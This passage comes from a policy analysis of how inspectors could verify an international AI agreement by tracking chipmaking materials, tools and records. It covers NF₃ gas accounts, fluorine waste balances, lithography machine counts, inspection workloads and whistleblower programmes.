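Plant accounts would therefore reveal most diversions on this scale at a typical large display factory, except those supplying a small hidden fab that uses little gas per wafer. Diversions spread across several plants would also be harder to detect. If ten 300-tonne plants each lost 3.2 tonnes, any one account would have a 13% chance of raising an alarm, and a test on the sum of all ten would have a 52% chance if their errors were independent.

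Keeping the error to 2% is hard, though the gas left in returned cylinders is the easier part to account for. Under the eCFR, an American fab must re-estimate the leftover gas if it changes the point at which it swaps cylinders by more than 5%. If a tenth of the gas normally stays behind, a 5% change in that tenth alters the fab's calculated use by only about half a percent.

Predicting how much gas the plant ought to need is harder. To get from 5.2% to 2% in the earlier illustration, inspectors would have to eliminate the errors from growth and early purchases, and reduce the stock and yield errors from 2% to 1.2% each. Counting the glass processed would deal with growth, and regular stocktakes with early purchases. The recipes would still be a problem, given the 20% discrepancy that American rules allow. Even rules this loose needed a lot of explaining. EPA's *Response to Comments Subpart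 I* (2015), the US environmental regulator's reply to comments on the rules, has separate headings on instrument accuracy, leftover gas and how to apportion gas among processes.

### Measuring the waste

Tracking fluorine is a way to check NF₃ use without relying on recipes. Exhaust equipment converts most of the fluorine in NF₃ into hydrogen fluoride. Plants commonly wash this out with water and add calcium, which turns it into solid calcium fluoride. Each tonne of NF₃ can produce about 1.65 tonnes of the solid, so a plant using 300 tonnes a year would produce about 500 tonnes. If someone sent 32 tonnes of the NF₃ elsewhere, about 53 tonnes of the solid would be missing.

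An inspector who could balance the fluorine to within 5% would have about a 69% chance of noticing. That may be optimistic, because the plant's hydrofluoric acid and other gases add fluorine, and the solid leaves as a wet sludge. The test would be most useful for clearing innocent plants whose gas accounts had raised an alarm. It would miss a hidden production line on the same site, because that line's fluorine would end up in the same waste.

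### Inspecting legacy fabs and locating tools

Legacy fabs with immersion lithography machines could convert to AI chips without any suspicious deliveries, so inspectors would have to look inside. Several methods that Baker describes for advanced fabs would also work there, including putting instruments on machines to record production, checking the building's layout for secret rooms and searching for undeclared machines.

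Inspectors could also calculate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. If each wafer needs 50 to 60 immersion exposures, an average 28 nm fab with three immersion machines could make at most 4,500 to 5,300 wafers of 7 nm chips a month. That limit would rule out the larger reference plant at this site but not the smaller one.

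Monitoring the gates would work better for goods coming in than for chips going out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile factory if they were large enough to carry a missile. A gas trailer or a lithography machine is much harder to overlook than the smaller plant's bare dies, which would weigh only about 1.6 tonnes a year, or 4 kg a day.

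For tools, the main question is where each one is. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compares three ways to answer it for AI chips:

- On-site inspections are effective but expensive, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports.
- Remote video costs less, but the owner could stage the scene or generate false footage with AI.
- Timing how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known places shows roughly where it is, but reveals little while the chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

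The timing method would require adding a security device to each lithography machine, and a machine in a crate would send no reply. Physical visits are more practical for these machines than for chips because there are so few of them. The world has perhaps 1,000 immersion machines, compared with the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

Inspectors might as well check every machine, because random sampling would save little effort. If three of 1,000 machines were missing, they would have to check about 540 for a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was gone. Toolmakers' technicians already visit many of the sites and could confirm serial numbers, though the toolmakers would have to agree to inform on their own customers.

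Someone would also have to pay for the checks. Avellar describes the budget of BIS, the American export-control agency, as too small for its existing work, even with the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. Private auditors could take on some of the inspections, but no system exists yet to accredit them.

### What the records would reveal

Purchase records contain some of a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. A rival who knew that a fab had bought 36,000 wafers and sold 1.1 million large dies could work out that its yield was about 50%. Gas use per wafer would give the rival some idea of how many films a process deposits, and the first orders for a new metal compound might reveal a process change years before the chips go on sale. A treaty body would hold this information for every competitor, which would make it attractive to spies.

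American regulators faced a milder version of this problem in climate reporting. The Federal Register's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Final Amendments and Confidentiality Determinations for Electronics* (2013) contains both their revised rules and their formal decisions on confidentiality.

The draft agreement has a procedure for AI training data that might also work for fab recipes. Reviewers could read the data on site under supervision, with their access logged, but could not take storage devices or data away. At a fab, inspectors could calculate expected gas use inside the building and report only the difference from actual use. The treaty body could add up these differences across plants, but it could not tell whether a surplus at 20 plants came from diversion or from a shared mistake about a new process, because that would require comparing their recipes.

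Baker offers some reason to think governments could accept this. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and nearly all countries have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities. But they negotiated those arrangements after seeing what nuclear weapons could do, whereas some of the risks from AI are still speculative. Chipmakers, unlike the operators of missile bases, also have to worry that a leaked recipe could help a competitor, even if every government keeps its promises.

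### The burden on everyone else

Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out about 2,900 nuclear inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. The same number would allow about ten visits a year to each of the 292 fabs that the OECD lists as able to make mature or advanced logic.

Full stocktakes would take much longer than ordinary visits. At a large nuclear facility, a stocktake can take ten inspectors one to two weeks. If a fab also took ten inspectors two weeks, a yearly stocktake at all 292 fabs would require about 41,000 inspector-days, or roughly 200 people working full time. Covering all 1,185 fabs in the OECD's data would require about 830 people. Including display and solar factories, gas suppliers and traders could bring the number of sites into the thousands, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do with AI chips.

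Stopping production would cost far more than the inspectors' salaries. Baker's calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would be about as affordable as nuclear inspections, but they assume that verifiers can check fabs without interrupting production. A fab that normally runs all year would lose about 0.5% of its annual output in a two-day stoppage.

A treaty could reduce the burden by monitoring some sites less closely. Wasil and colleagues point to the chemical weapons inspectorate, which sorts chemicals into three schedules and inspects plants more intensively where the risk is higher. US rules in the eCFR also allow a simpler emissions calculation for any fluorinated gas that a fab uses in amounts below 50 kg a year. Exempting NF₃ users below that level would leave little of the gas unmonitored, since 120 such plants together would use less than 6 tonnes a year.

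Display and solar factories need not account for everything they buy. A solar factory's wafers cannot become chip wafers, so inspectors could ignore them and look only at its gases and chemicals. A 200 mm legacy fab with no immersion lithography machines might need to report only its largest gas purchases and any new equipment.

### When a country supplies itself

All these measures work best when the supplier is outside the suspected country. If one government has power over the producer, the trader and the customer, as China's does for much of its NF₃, it can make false records agree.

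Auditing the producer's total sales would not replace the missing customer accounts. Even with a 2% error, the detection threshold for Peric's yearly sales of 10,600 tonnes would be about 700 tonnes, far more than either reference plant would use. Auditing the hydrofluoric acid from which producers obtain fluorine would work even less well, because the acid also goes into refrigerants and plastics. Inspectors would have to watch cylinders being filled and follow each one to its destination, and they would still miss any undeclared producer.

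Foreign suppliers' records would remain useful only for goods that the country cannot yet make well enough, such as EUV machines. As the country learned to make more of these goods, the treaty would weaken even if no one broke its rules.

### Whether to track materials at all

Al Ramiah and colleagues favour tracking materials because it could stop a violation early. An inspector who finds diverted goods before they reach a production line prevents the chips from being made, instead of having to deal with working chips in a hidden data centre. A fab also has to keep reordering materials, even if the state bought its machines years before a treaty.

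The draft agreement prioritizes tools, memory, logic production and packaging because few companies control them. According to the draft, monitoring these steps would have little effect on other chips. It is stricter about equipment than about AI chips because a chip is typically useful for only a few years, whereas a country that joined the treaty, built a supply chain and then withdrew could keep making new ones.

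Koopmanschap and Barten report that no one can currently match TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield, which strengthens the case that production is concentrated. They also stress that if monitoring failed, governments could halt production, because so few facilities are involved. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests confirming such a shutdown by satellite and by monitoring electricity. A halt would cover only known facilities, so it would not stop a hidden fab that had already obtained its tools and used ordinary memory.

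Nuclear history is the best support for Scher and Thiergart's view that intelligence and whistleblowers may be enough. Baker examined four countries where international inspectors investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigations began. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Routine safeguards did not start the investigation in any of the four countries.

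This record is persuasive but small, and it can't include facilities that nobody found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because that depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 300 people work on a hidden line and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. That falls to 26% if each has a 0.1% chance.

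Rewards might raise those odds. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties resulting from the financial crimes they report. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. But Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could prevent staff from contacting inspectors, and they suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy.

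These positions are closer than they appear. Koopmanschap helped write both the proposal to track materials and the paper that emphasises concentrated suppliers. Scher helped write both the draft agreement and the earlier report that suggests whistleblowers may be enough. The positions differ mainly on what deserves money and political effort first, and the arithmetic favours tools, memory and human sources over a worldwide search through gas sales.

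Material records are much more useful once inspectors suspect a particular fab. When they test every fab, nearly all the alarms are false. But a credible tip might already put the probability of a hidden line at one fab at 30%. If that fab then fails a test that detects 95% of hidden lines and wrongly flags 5% of fabs without one, the probability rises to 89%. If it passes, the probability falls to 2%.

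Baker gives a nuclear example of records used this way. When inspectors asked Syria about suspicious material, the government told them it was for radiation shielding in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

A treaty could require plants and suppliers to file sealed records regularly and let inspectors open them only when they had grounds for suspicion. This would expose fewer trade secrets and need far fewer inspectors than continuous accounting, though every plant would still have to keep the records. Filing them in advance would also make it harder to invent an innocent history after an accusation. A government could still file false records from the start, so inspectors would also want matching records from a supplier that the government did not control.
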